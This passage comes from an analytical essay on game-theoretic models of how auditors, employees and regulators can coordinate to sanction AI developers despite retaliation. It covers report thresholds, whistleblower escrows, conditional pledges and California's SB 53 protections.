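The safe number can be far above the quorum. If ten monitors are enough for the sanction to succeed and only ten take part, each expects to end up worse off, losing 27 from retaliation and gaining 9. The group therefore has to reach the larger of the quorum and the safe number.

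If all monitors decide simultaneously, a pool of more than 30 has an equilibrium in which everyone acts, as well as the familiar one in which nobody does. To eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone acts, the developer would need to be able to punish more than a tenth of the pool, a number that grows with the pool and exceeds 100 people in a pool of 1,000.

Monitors who act one at a time are more exposed. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, model patient activists who decide in turn whether to join a protest, can see how many have already joined, and can't withdraw later. If there were no government and joining were worthwhile for a group of ten, all ten would join. The tenth would join once nine had, so the ninth could join knowing that the tenth would follow, and so on back to the first.

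If the government can crack down only once, it prefers to wait while its threat still keeps people away, because anyone who comes after the crackdown can join without fear. When one more member would make the crowd too large to frighten, the government gains nothing by waiting, and activists can expect it to strike.

With the numbers from the table, but a gain of 8.9 instead of 9 to avoid the tie at 30, the smallest safe number is 31. Suppose 29 monitors have acted and a 30th is deciding whether to join them. If she joins and the developer waits, the 31st will be safe, and so will everyone after her. The developer will therefore strike as soon as the 30th joins. The 30th would then face an expected loss of 9 for a gain of 8.9, so she stays out, and the group stops at 29.

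If the sanction needs 30 or more monitors, 29 achieve nothing and nobody begins. Jehiel and Leduc show that, in general, nobody acts if the number needed to make acting worthwhile is larger than the smallest safe number minus two. A group that needs only ten can still succeed, which adds to the case for sanctions with a low quorum.

Oddly, a more powerful developer may face a larger group. If it could punish six monitors instead of three, the smallest safe number would be 61 and the group could grow to 59, because the developer would wait longer before striking. A sanction that needs 40 monitors would then become possible. This holds only if retaliation does nothing except hurt individuals. If a crackdown can also break up the group, say by seizing its funds, a government with a good enough chance of success will strike as soon as the first person joins, so nobody joins.

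This result also depends on the developer having only one opportunity to punish. Suppose it can still punish three monitors, but separately and whenever it chooses. It then gives up less by punishing one early, because it can still punish others later, so monitors believe its threats sooner. By Jehiel and Leduc's formula, the group can then grow to no more than seven. Nobody will now start a sanction that needs ten monitors, although such a sanction was possible when the developer had to use all three punishments together. AI developers usually fire, sue or exclude people one case at a time, so this version probably describes them better.

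### Striking the first to speak

Random punishment becomes less frightening as the group grows, but a developer can avoid this by punishing people in a set order. Jehiel and Leduc (2024), in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, suppose that a lobby makes a binding announcement that it will punish politicians in the order in which they speak against it. The first to speak is certain to be punished, however many follow, so nobody wants to be first and nobody speaks. The lobby needs the means to punish only one person, and if everyone believes the threat, it never has to punish anyone.

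With the earlier numbers, the first monitor to act would lose 90 to gain 9 whether the pool has ten members or 10,000, so adding monitors doesn't help. A subpoena to one small nonprofit, or heavy campaign spending against one legislator, can deter the other monitors if they conclude that whoever acts first will be targeted next.

The strategy requires the developer to keep its word even when it would rather not, and to know who acted first. If several monitors act together, or if the developer can see who took part but not in what order, it can do no better than pick one of them at random, so the risk to each monitor again falls as more take part.

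Hiding *how many* have acted can also help monitors, for a different reason. In the 2026 model, this can happen when the government knows the size of the protest but activists have only a rough indication of it. Carrying out its punishment would use up the government's only threat and free everyone else to join, so it may keep waiting in the hope that the next few activists will stay at home. Meanwhile, the protest can grow too large for punishment to deter anyone. Jehiel and Leduc show that an equilibrium exists in which nearly everyone joins, and conclude that the government would do better if an independent source published the true number. Other equilibria may exist, so monitors can't rely on secrecy alone to get past the dangerous stage.

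Responding quickly can partly substitute for a larger legal budget. If a developer takes a year to respond, 60 monitors may have acted by then, and with three punishments available each of them expects to lose only 4.5. A developer that responds within a day can punish the first monitor before any others act. The 2024 paper concluded that a quick enough response deters everybody, even without a commitment to punish in order. Jehiel and Leduc (2025), a revised version with the same title, pointed out that a developer able to punish only one monitor may not want to punish the first. Doing so would leave a second monitor with nothing to fear, whereas holding back leaves the second facing a 50% chance of losing 90, which keeps her from acting. Knowing this, the first monitor may act after all. In the revised version, a quick response deters everyone only if the sanction also requires enough monitors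 that a small group would have no effect.

Monitors who don't fear punishment can use up the developer's capacity to punish. If the developer can punish three people and three monitors will act regardless, the others can follow safely once it has punished those three. The developer's best response is to identify the fearless monitors and leave them alone, keeping its threat for people it can frighten. A retired engineer with no shares in the company may therefore criticise it for years without being punished, but this is poor evidence that a current employee could safely do the same.

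### Experiments in which the target can hit back

Most laboratory studies of punishment, including the one by Molleman and colleagues, protect the punisher from retaliation. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, removed that protection in one version of the experiment. Members of a group chose how much to contribute to a common fund, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In the version without protection, those who were punished could pay to reduce their punishers' earnings in return.

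About a quarter of punishments led to retaliation. This made people less willing to punish members who contributed little, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than groups with no punishment at all, since they paid for punishment and retaliation and got little cooperation in return.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair found something similar in 2007. People took revenge on those who punished them, which reduced contributions. They also punished members who had failed to punish others, which raised contributions, but by less. A group of monitors that pressures its idle members can therefore offset part of the damage from retaliation, though probably not all of it.

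In both experiments the two sides were equally strong, and a punisher who suffered retaliation lost a little money. A large AI developer can do far more damage to a critic than the critic can do to it. But some of the retaliation in the laboratory came from anger, and a company with lawyers and a public image may be more restrained than an angry student. The finding that retaliation need not be frequent to work still carries over to AI developers. Three-quarters of punishers in Nikiforakis's experiment suffered no retaliation, and people still became reluctant to punish.

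### Signs that a developer is dividing its monitors

The easiest check is to compare how a developer treats monitors who do similar work. If it withdraws access from two auditors who published criticism and keeps it for three who did not, it may be responding to the quality of their work or trying to divide them. Comparing the auditors' qualifications and past reports can help show which. One case proves little, but a pattern over several years is hard to explain by quality alone.

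Separate approaches, short deadlines and confidential terms can also be signs that a developer wants each monitor to believe that the rest have signed. Companies have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, such as protecting trade secrets, but these rarely require a monitor to hide that she has signed an agreement. If she can't disclose that, the other monitors can't correct a false belief about how many have signed.

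A developer's choice of target can indicate why it retaliated. A developer seeking compensation or trying to stop a leak would probably pursue whoever did the most damage. One that wants to frighten other monitors has more reason to pursue whoever spoke first, or a previously favoured monitor who defended a victim. If a small group with little influence faces an expensive legal fight while larger critics who later said the same thing face none, intimidation is the more likely explanation.

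The monitors' behaviour may show that the developer has already divided them. For example, auditors might protest when one of them loses access but say nothing when the company fires an employee for raising the same concern. If each kind of monitor defends only its own members, the developer can deal with one kind at a time.

Finally, the developer can stop the monitors by signing up fewer than n − m + 1 of them, because the rest can count how many are still free to act. In the basic model with a quorum of ten, c = 1, v = 10 and R = 9, the pool-size formula requires 19 monitors. With exactly 19, making a quorum impossible would take ten contracts. But if the others learn that even one monitor has signed, only 18 remain, and a monitor who considers every number of others equally likely to act will no longer take the risk.

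## Deciding how many reports should trigger a sanction

In the earlier calculations, no monitor accused an innocent developer. Real reports can be mistaken or malicious, and outsiders often can't check them, for example when an employee describes a conversation that nobody recorded. A regulator, a court or the monitors themselves must then decide how many reports are enough to trigger a sanction. This number is separate from the quorum, since two sanctions might be enough to deter a developer even if it takes five reports to convince anyone that a violation happened.

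### Voting on a joint response

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a military alliance whose members jointly own a weapon and vote on whether to use it. An adversary gains B if it attacks and the alliance does nothing, and loses C if the alliance responds. If r is the chance of a joint response, an attack is worth (1 − r) × B − r × C on average, so the adversary attacks if

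r < B / (B + C).

Members may also vote to respond when no attack has happened, because of an accident or a false alarm. Requiring fewer votes makes the alliance more likely to respond, whether or not there was an attack.

The same reasoning applies to the three monitors. The developer gains 10 from the violation. Suppose that a joint sanction reduces its payoff by 16, however many monitors voted for it. Since the developer keeps its gain, it ends up 6 worse off, so C is 6 and violating benefits it on average if the chance of a joint sanction is below 10/16, or 62.5%. Suppose also that each monitor recognises a real violation with probability 0.8, sees one with probability 0.1 when there is none, and judges independently of the others.

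Under majority rule, two of the three votes are enough to trigger the sanction. After a real violation, all three monitors vote for the sanction with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The chance of a sanction is therefore 89.6%, which deters the developer. If the developer is innocent, each monitor votes for the sanction with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the same calculation gives a 2.8% chance of a sanction.

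If every monitor must report a violation to trigger a sanction, the chance of sanctioning a real violation is only 51.2%, so the developer can expect to gain from violating. The chance of sanctioning an innocent developer is 0.1%.

| Votes needed | Chance of sanctioning a real violation | Does the violation pay? | Chance of sanctioning an innocent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | No | 27.1% |
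| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | No | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | Yes | 0.1% |

Unanimity works even worse in larger groups. Ten monitors with the same accuracy would all recognise a real violation only 11% of the time. A developer could also block any sanction by winning over a single monitor.

Aambø compared voting rules for an alliance of four under 14 sets of assumptions about how accurate its members are. Equal votes separated real attacks from false alarms best on average, and letting one member decide did worst. Unequal votes could do better than equal votes when the most accurate members had the most weight, but did worse when they had the least. The best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule. With this threshold, the alliance responded to 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one case in which members were almost guessing.

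A 12% error rate might be acceptable for opening an inquiry, but not for launching a nuclear weapon. Aambø chose the threshold with the largest gap between the rates of correct and false responses, which treats a wrongful sanction and a missed violation as equally serious. A group that considers a wrongful sanction worse should require more votes.

The calculation also depends on members making independent mistakes, which Aambø considers highly unlikely in a real alliance. If all three monitors rely on the same test, they will make the same mistakes, and their combined votes will be no more accurate than one monitor's. They will sanction an innocent developer 10% of the time under any of the three rules.

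### Punishing an innocent developer

A group that can deter a developer can also seriously harm an innocent one. Suppose the three monitors vote by majority on 100 cases, five of which are real violations. On average, they sanction 4.5 of the five violators and 2.7 of the 95 innocent developers, so 37% of their sanctions are wrongful. If deterrence improves and only one case in 100 is a real violation, they sanction an average of 0.9 violators and 2.8 innocent developers. About three-quarters of their sanctions are then wrongful, even though the monitors are as accurate as before.

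Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence. Aambø's condition assumes that an adversary who holds back is safe, but a developer that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to comply. What matters to it is how much a violation *raises* the chance of a sanction. The violation doesn't pay if

(chance of a sanction if it violates − chance if it complies) × cost of the sanction ≥ G.

Suppose the joint sanction imposes a loss of 13 on the developer instead of 16. If one report is enough to trigger it, a violation raises the chance of a sanction from 27.1% to 99.2%. This adds an expected loss of 9.4, which is too small to deter the developer even though the monitors will almost certainly punish the violation. If two reports are needed, the chance rises from 2.8% to 89.6%, and the added expected loss of 11.3 is enough to deter the developer. Requiring a second report can therefore both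 protect innocent developers and deter violations.

### How requiring two reports can make witnesses less credible

Aambø's alliance members vote according to what they believe happened. Witnesses who fear retaliation also consider whether anyone will back them up, so the number of reports required can affect how truthfully they report. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) analyses this with a model of one offender, two witnesses and a judge.

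The offender has two opportunities to commit an offence. He gains a little from each offence but loses far more if the judge convicts him. Each witness sees only one opportunity. For example, if a manager oversees two projects, an engineer on each might know whether the manager skipped the safety tests on that project, but not on the other.

Each witness privately decides whether to accuse the offender. Three things affect her decision:

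- If she saw an offence, a conviction is worth 1 to her.
- She may have a grudge against the offender or a liking for him, which makes a conviction worth more or less to her whether or not she saw anything.
- If she accuses him, he retaliates, and this costs her more if the judge acquits him than if the judge convicts.

The judge sees only the accusations. Suppose a witness who saw an offence reports it with probability 0.6, and one who saw nothing makes a false accusation with probability 0.2. The table shows the offender's chance of conviction under two rules. Under the first, the judge convicts only if both witnesses report. Under the second, the judge convicts half the time after one report and always after two.

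| Offences committed | Both reports required | Chance rises in proportion to reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 20% |
| One | 12% | 40% |
| Two | 36% | 60% |

When the judge requires both reports to convict, the first offence adds 8 percentage points to the chance of conviction and the second adds another 24. If the penalty is severe, the offender must be roughly indifferent between committing one offence and committing none. If he never offended, the judge would know that every report was false and ignore them all, which would make offending safe. But if the first offence is only just worthwhile, the second is not, because it adds three times the risk for the same gain, so the offender commits at most one.

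Because of this restraint, a witness who saw an offence knows that the other saw nothing, so she expects the other to report with probability 0.2. A witness who saw nothing can't rule out that the other saw an offence. Suppose the offender commits no offence half of the time and otherwise picks one of his two opportunities at random. A witness who saw nothing then expects the other to have seen an offence with probability 1/3, and to report with probability 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3. A false accuser is therefore more likely than a truthful accuser to be supported by the other witness's report.

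Suppose further that retaliation costs a witness 0.2 after an acquittal and nothing after a conviction. If t is the chance that the other witness reports, reporting pays when

t × (value of a conviction to her) ≥ (1 − t) × 0.2.

For the witness who saw an offence, t is 0.2, so she reports if a conviction is worth at least 0.8 to her. Convicting a real offender is worth 1 to her before her feelings about him count, so she reports unless she likes him enough to reduce this by more than 0.2. For the witness who saw nothing, t is one third, and she accuses him if she has a grudge worth at least 0.4. The gap between the cutoffs, from a liking of 0.2 to a grudge of 0.4, is 0.6. It would be 1 if both witnesses expected the same support, so a report is weaker evidence of an offence than it would be in that case.

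A heavier penalty makes this worse. The offender will offend only if convictions are rare, so a witness who reports will probably suffer retaliation without securing a conviction. Her decision then depends more on what she expects the other witness to do and less on what she saw. As the penalty becomes very large compared with the gain from an offence, the two cutoffs converge until reports carry almost no information.

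Weak reports in turn lead to more offences. If the judge convicts only when at least 90% sure that the offender is guilty of something, and the reports reveal almost nothing, the judge must already be almost 90% sure before hearing them in order to convict. In equilibrium, offences therefore happen almost 90% of the time. If they were less common, the judge would not convict even on two reports, and the offender would have no reason to hold back. Lowering the threshold to 10% brings offences below 10%, but then 90% of the people convicted are innocent.

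### When the response should rise with the number of reports

Under the proportional rule in the table, each offence adds 20 percentage points to the chance of conviction, whether or not the offender commits the other, so he decides on each independently. A witness therefore cannot infer from what she saw what the other witness saw, so truthful and false accusers expect the same support, and their cutoffs stay 1 apart. This makes reports more credible and the offender less likely to offend at all. But he sometimes commits both offences, which never happens when the judge requires both reports.

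Which rule leads to fewer offences depends on two quantities. One is how truthful witnesses are under the proportional rule, measured by how many times likelier a witness is to report if she saw an offence than if she did not. The other is e, the largest share of wrongful convictions that society will accept. Pei and Strulovici show that the proportional rule is better if

truthfulness ratio > 1 + (1 − e) / (2e).

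The next table uses their formulas to show the lowest average number of offences, out of a possible two, when the gain from an offence is very small compared with the penalty.

| Accepted share of wrongful convictions | Both reports required | Proportional, ratio of 2 | Proportional, ratio of 3 | Proportional, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
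| 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The proportional rule is better when false accusations are rare or society accepts more mistakes. Otherwise it is better to require both reports.

A stricter limit on the share of convictions that are wrongful goes with more offences. When reports contain almost no information about who is guilty, the judge convicts innocent and guilty people at nearly the same rate. For nine out of ten convicted people to be guilty, about nine out of ten potential offenders must then be guilty. A low share of wrongful convictions is therefore poor evidence that a system works well.

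The question a judge asks can determine which rule she follows, even if she doesn't deliberately choose one. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a defendant committed each of two unrelated offences, and she convicts only above 90%. Neither offence meets her standard, but the chance that he committed at least one is 96%. Pei and Strulovici find that, when the penalty is severe, a judge who asks whether he committed *any* offence will convict only if both witnesses report, while one who asks about a *particular* offence will follow the proportional rule.

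Judging each offence separately can produce verdicts that are hard to defend. If conviction requires a probability above 50%, a judge using this approach would acquit a defendant who certainly committed one of two equally likely offences, but convict a defendant who had a 51% chance of having committed a single offence. Judges would be tempted to make exceptions, so an institution that wants the benefits of this approach has to bind itself to it in advance.

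### More witnesses and lighter penalties

In an earlier version of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) also consider other numbers of witnesses. With only one, a heavier penalty makes her report *more* credible. As convictions become rarer, a witness needs a stronger reason to risk retaliation, and few people who haven't seen an offence have a strong enough grudge. With a very large penalty, offences almost disappear.

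The opposite happens when there are two or more witnesses and the judge asks whether the offender committed any offence. Adding witnesses makes each one more likely to report, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, but more of the reports are false, so they are less informative even taken together. Each additional witness also makes an offence more likely. When the penalty is large, the judge convicts only if every witness reports. Pei and Strulovici (2024) retain this result for three or more witnesses in *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?*.

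This result doesn't mean that a developer should have fewer auditors, because the model assumes that each new witness brings a new opportunity for an offense that only she can see. When three auditors test the same AI system, one who finds a violation has reason to expect that the others will find it too, so she can expect more support than an auditor who makes a false report.

A lighter penalty can make reports credible again even when witnesses see different offences. Within a range of moderate penalties in the 2020 paper, a single report is sometimes enough to convict, and a second report adds less to the chance of conviction than the first. An offender who has committed one offence then risks little more by committing the other, so he commits both or neither. A witness who saw an offence therefore expects that the other witness saw one too, which encourages her to report it. If retaliation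 is severe enough, this can make offences very rare.

This contrasts with Becker's analysis, in which raising the punishment reduces offences. But people who do offend now do so twice, and the right range of penalties depends on the offender's gain, which outsiders seldom know. The problem also arises only where the penalty for a conviction far exceeds the gain from an offence, such as when a developer could lose its licence over a small breach. Where a violation is worth billions and the fine is a few million, reducing the fine would make the violation more attractive.

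Another option is to convict whenever anyone reports. With a severe penalty, this would stop all offences, but any false report would convict an innocent person. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, suggest paying a witness who is the only accuser, to make up for the retaliation she suffers. Such payments can make reports almost as credible as they would be if there were only one witness. However, the public has to fund them, and an offender and a witness could conspire to collect them. Fining witnesses who stayed silent could raise the money instead, but people would then accuse someone merely because they expected others to.

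### Hiding whether anyone reported

A developer can retaliate only if it has some idea of who reported it. Keeping names secret may not be enough, because the authority's response can reveal the informant. If inspectors visit a laboratory only after a complaint, their arrival shows that somebody complained, and in a small team the manager may easily guess who it was.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a case with one informant, one possible offender and an authority that can't verify the informant's reports. The offender threatens to retaliate against the informant if the authority intervenes. The more closely interventions follow reports, the more precisely the offender can punish reporting, so an authority that responds too readily to reports stops receiving them.

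Suppose a regulator oversees 100 teams, each with one employee who could report a violation, and ten of them report one. If the regulator inspects only those ten teams, every inspection reveals an informant. A manager can frighten his employee into silence by threatening to fire her if inspectors arrive, and if this works, he never has to carry out the threat. If the regulator also inspects 20 of the other 90 teams at random, only a third of its inspections follow a report. A manager who fires the employee after every inspection will now often lose someone who stayed silent, which makes the threat harder to carry out.

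This protection requires the regulator to make 20 inspections of teams nobody complained about, although some of these inspections may uncover violations. The regulator could hide its informants further by ignoring some reports, but it would then miss violations it had been told about.

Protecting informants can also make false reports more common. In Pei and Strulovici's 2020 model, reducing the harm informants suffer from retaliation makes reports more credible when the judge asks whether the offender committed any offence. But when the judge considers each offence separately, some harm to informants is useful because it discourages people with minor grudges from reporting. Pei and Strulovici raise a similar concern about keeping reports secret unless both witnesses come forward, since people could then make false accusations without risk.

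### Pooling audit findings and incident reports

Nobody designed these models for AI developers, so any lesson for audits and incident reports is an inference. The number of reports to require depends first on whether they describe the same event. If three auditors have tested the same AI model for the same fault, requiring two of them to agree is a reasonable starting point. This rule guards against a single mistake and keeps one auditor bribed by the developer from blocking the finding. The auditors should use different tests where possible and reach their conclusions before seeing one another's results. If two of them ran the same test, their agreement should count as one report.

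Reports about different events call for more care. If a regulator receives one complaint about skipped safety tests, one about a concealed security breach and one about misleading customers, it should judge each on its own evidence and increase the penalty with the number of violations it establishes. If it instead revoked the developer's licence after any three complaints, the developer would have a reason to keep its violations few and spread them among people who don't know of one another. An employee who saw one violation would then have good reason to fear that nobody else had anything to report.

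Requiring less evidence for an inspection than for a penalty would also help. An unnecessary inspection harms a developer far less than a wrongful sanction, so one credible report could be enough to start one. Inspectors can then look for evidence they can check, such as test records and access logs, so the number of people who complained matters less. If the regulator also inspects at random, the developer can't treat an inspection as proof that someone complained.

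Whoever pools the reports should set the threshold before any arrive. Otherwise, they will be tempted to lower it for an unpopular developer and raise it for a powerful one. But if they publish the threshold, the developer learns how many monitors it must silence.

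## Giving monitors reason to expect that others will act

However carefully an authority pools reports, it will receive few if each monitor expects the others to stay silent. Merchants who traded abroad in medieval Europe had a similar problem with the rulers of foreign cities. A ruler would promise to protect them, but once they arrived he could seize their goods or let his subjects rob them. The merchants could rarely send an army, so their main sanction was to stay away, which cost the ruler the taxes they paid.

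### How merchants made a boycott credible

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, modelled why this sanction often failed and how guilds, associations that regulated their members' trade, made it work. Greif repeated the model in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Some invented numbers show the logic.

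Suppose that a city's yearly trade with x merchants is worth x × (200 − x). Trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The average merchant then accounts for 100, but the last to arrive adds only 1, because she mostly takes business from the rest. The ruler earns a tenth of the value of all trade and looks three years ahead. If he cheats one merchant, he gains a fifth of the value of her goods, or 20.

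| Who stays away after he cheats one merchant | Fall in yearly trade | Ruler's loss over three years |
|---|---|---|
| She alone | 1 | 0.3 |
| She and four friends | 25 | 7.5 |
| She and eight friends | 81 | 24.3 |
| All 100 merchants | 10,000 | 3,000 |

The ruler can safely cheat a merchant who has only four friends. If the same trade were divided among 1,000 smaller merchants, 26 of them would have to stay away to deter him from cheating one. If the city had 50 merchants, he would gain 30 by cheating one and lose slightly more than 30 if she alone stayed away, so he would have no reason to cheat. Merchants were therefore safest while the ruler needed each of them, and they lost that safety as trade grew.

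An embargo by everyone would deter the ruler, but merchants tend to break it. Once they have all left the city, each one who returns is valuable again, so the ruler has good reason to treat her honestly. In the example, he could gain 1,000 by cheating 50 merchants and lose only 750 over the next three years if he went on trading with the other 50. So besides announcing an embargo, the merchants need a way to keep their own members from breaking it.

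Bruges seems to have exploited this weakness. In 1280 the German merchants there and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to another town, then returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local office had no power over Germans trading elsewhere. In 1284 the German towns embargoed Norway, and when Bremen refused to take part, the others shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. The Germans next boycotted Bruges from 1307 to 1309, this time alone, and Bruges kept the resulting agreement for decades. During another embargo, in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break it, but Cologne refused and Bruges came to terms with the Germans.

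The guilds could discipline their members because membership was valuable. A merchant who broke an embargo could lose trading rights in her home town, so those rights worked like a deposit. Monitors can use the same idea. If a monitor forfeits D by staying out of a sanction, the confidence she needs in order to act falls to

(c + R − D) / (v + R).

In the game with three monitors, a forfeit of 2 reduces it from 71% to 43%, and a forfeit of 5 reduces it to zero.

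Historians and economists dispute how much this explains. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to enforce embargoes internally. Dessí and Ogilvie go further in *Social Capital and Collusion*, pointing out that most guilds were local bodies that paid their own rulers for monopoly rights, and that rivalry between guilds in the big trading centres made a joint boycott very unlikely. The events in Bruges fit the theory well, but they concern one city, and much else changed there between 1280 and 1307.

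A ruler whom nobody could punish would have trouble attracting trade, which may explain why many rulers let merchants hold assemblies and elect consuls, even though organised merchants could hurt them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models the same problem for a leader who needs captains to fight for him. If the captains can't communicate, he can cheat them one at a time, and because they know this, few will serve. If they meet at a court where the leader can lose the support of all of them over one captain's complaint, more of them believe his promises. An AI developer that needs the public's trust might likewise gain by letting its auditors share their findings with each other, but it would gain much less if it no longer needed that trust.

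### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Some merchants also agreed in advance on what counted as cheating and who would judge it. In 1261 a group of Flemish merchants who bought English wool agreed not to trade with anyone who cheated a member, and appointed one man in each of their cities to judge complaints.

A shared standard of this kind gives each monitor more reason to expect the others to act. Suppose that one of the three monitors is sure she has seen a violation, but thinks each of the others has only a 40% chance of agreeing and acting. The chance that at least one joins her is 64%, below the 71% she needs. If a public ruling raises the 40% to 80%, the chance that at least one joins her rises to 96%.

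Hadfield and Weingast work out what properties a standard must have to produce this effect. It must be public, clear, stable and general, so that monitors can look it up, interpret it in the same way and predict how it will apply to cases nobody foresaw. Somebody must also make the final decision on ambiguous cases, using reasoning that would lead any other judge to the same result. Medieval Iceland gave this role to an official called the Law Speaker, although it had no central force to carry out his rulings.

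The standard must also prohibit conduct that matters to each monitor whose help is essential. Even a buyer whom the seller has not cheated loses something by joining a boycott, so she will join only if the standard prohibits enough of what she objects to. Employees, for example, have little reason to defend a code that protects auditors' access to models but does not cover the dismissal of employees.

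A ruling can also coordinate monitors on doing nothing. If a respected body finds that a developer broke no rule, each monitor will expect the others to hold back, even if most of them privately disagree with the finding. This gives developers a reason to try to influence the body, since they may need to persuade only the people who interpret the standard instead of several monitors.

### Announcements and conditional pledges

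A monitor who publicly announces that she will act also gives the others more reason to expect action, but she can still change her mind. Developers that promise restraint can change their minds too. In September 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These steps were voluntary, and efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress. Each company knows what the others have promised, but is less sure that they will keep their word if a rival pulls ahead.

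A *conditional pledge* is a promise to act that binds only if enough others make it too. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same principle, known as an assurance contract, when they charge backers only if a project reaches its funding target.

Suppose the three monitors can sign a pledge that takes effect once two have signed, and the organiser keeps all names secret until then. A monitor who signs gets 2 if the pledge takes effect and 0 if it does not. She can't end up acting alone, so she no longer needs any confidence that the others will act. If the effort of signing reduces what she gets by 0.1, she needs a 5% chance that at least one of the others will sign, instead of the 71% she needed before.

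Even so, monitors may not sign if they all expect the pledge to fail. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying signers a small bonus whenever a pledge misses its target. With a bonus of 0.2 in the example, each monitor does better by signing, whatever the others do. If the monitors all understand this, they all sign, and the organiser never pays the bonus.

Free riding makes the target harder to choose. Suppose all three monitors benefit from a successful sanction and the target is two. A monitor who expects the other two to sign will stay out. Raising the target to three removes this temptation, since the pledge then fails without her, but it also lets the developer block the pledge by winning over one monitor instead of two. If the developer retaliates even after a successful sanction, the target should be at least the safe number.

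Pledges can also fail in practice. If the list leaks before enough monitors have signed, the developer learns whom to punish while the signers are still too few to act. Once the pledge takes effect, each signer must still decide whether to keep it, and she again needs 71% confidence that another will. A deposit solves this in theory, since a monitor who would forfeit 5 has nothing to gain by backing out. But a court is unlikely to make an engineer resign because she pledged to, and the people most vulnerable to retaliation may be the least able to afford a deposit.

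### Escrows that wait for a second report

An *information escrow* applies the same idea to reports. A witness deposits her allegation with a trusted agent, who passes it on only after receiving a set number of other allegations against the same person. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) developed the idea in *Information Escrows*, mainly for sexual harassment, where the first accuser often faces an attack on her credibility and the second finds it easier to speak. They suggest it could also help whistleblowers.

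The escrow mainly reduces the retaliation a lone reporter can expect, because the developer doesn't learn about her report unless somebody else has come forward. It can also make reports more convincing. A witness who doesn't know of any earlier allegation can't be copying it, so two matching accounts support each other unless the witnesses planned them together.

However, some reports never leave the escrow. Suppose that without an escrow, each witness to a violation would report it openly with probability 0.2. With an escrow that waits for two reports, each witness deposits a report with probability 0.5, and nobody reports openly.

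| Witnesses | Chance the authority hears, without an escrow | Chance the authority hears, with an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 25% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 99% |

With two witnesses, the authority hears of fewer violations, although each witness is more than twice as willing to come forward. This fits Ayres and Unkovic's view that escrows are most useful where people currently report too little and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. Ayres and Unkovic would also let depositors report directly at any time, so the authority would hear of some violations it would otherwise miss.

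The nonprofit Callisto has run such an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at American colleges since 2015. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 10,506 people, or 9.1% of the undergraduates with access, had visited its campus websites since the launch. Users placed 30.1% of completed records in the escrow and sent 13.7% directly to their college. Of the records in the escrow, 15% matched another that year, compared with 10% over the whole period since 2015. Survivors who visited the site were six times as likely as others to report an assault, according to the report, but this probably exaggerates the site's effect because people who look for a way to report are already more inclined to do so.

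Later figures are harder to interpret. Callisto opened its system to every US college in 2023, according to Callisto's *Our Impact*. Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto*, an undated page from a law firm, puts the share of survivors who have matched at about one in 40. If that is right, a larger pool has not produced more matches per person, perhaps because users are spread thinly across many more colleges. Callisto also used to notify the college after a match, but it now tells each survivor separately and offers her a confidential adviser, so a match need not lead to a report.

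An escrow for AI employees might find matches more easily. Two survivors' reports match only if the same person assaulted both, but a whole team may know that a company skipped a safety test. But the agent would have to decide which reports concern the same event, and the company may release the model before a second engineer comes forward. So the agent could ask depositors, after a month or before a planned release, whether they want to report alone.

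### Protecting people who speak

The employee in the earlier table, who stood to lose 90 from retaliation, needed 91% confidence that enough others would act. Suppose a new law entitles her to recover 80% of that loss, but she has only an even chance of winning her case. Her expected loss from retaliation falls from 90 to 54, but the confidence she needs falls only to 86%. The pool needed for a quorum of ten falls from 100 to 64. The law would have to remove nine-tenths of the loss from retaliation to bring the confidence she needs down to 53%.

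California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, falls short of this. It protects reports of a *catastrophic risk*, which the California Labor Code (*California § 1107*, 2025) defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of it. If the danger breaks no law, the act protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and exactly who counts is unclear. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a lawful but reckless release may therefore have no protection. Outside testers often work under contract, and the act does not protect contractors. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to the California Assembly.

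The act also prohibits agreements that would stop covered employees from reporting, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the person who reported every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, a company can inform covered employees of their rights through a yearly written notice that all of them acknowledge. Such a notice may also slightly raise expected participation, since each employee learns that her colleagues know their rights too.

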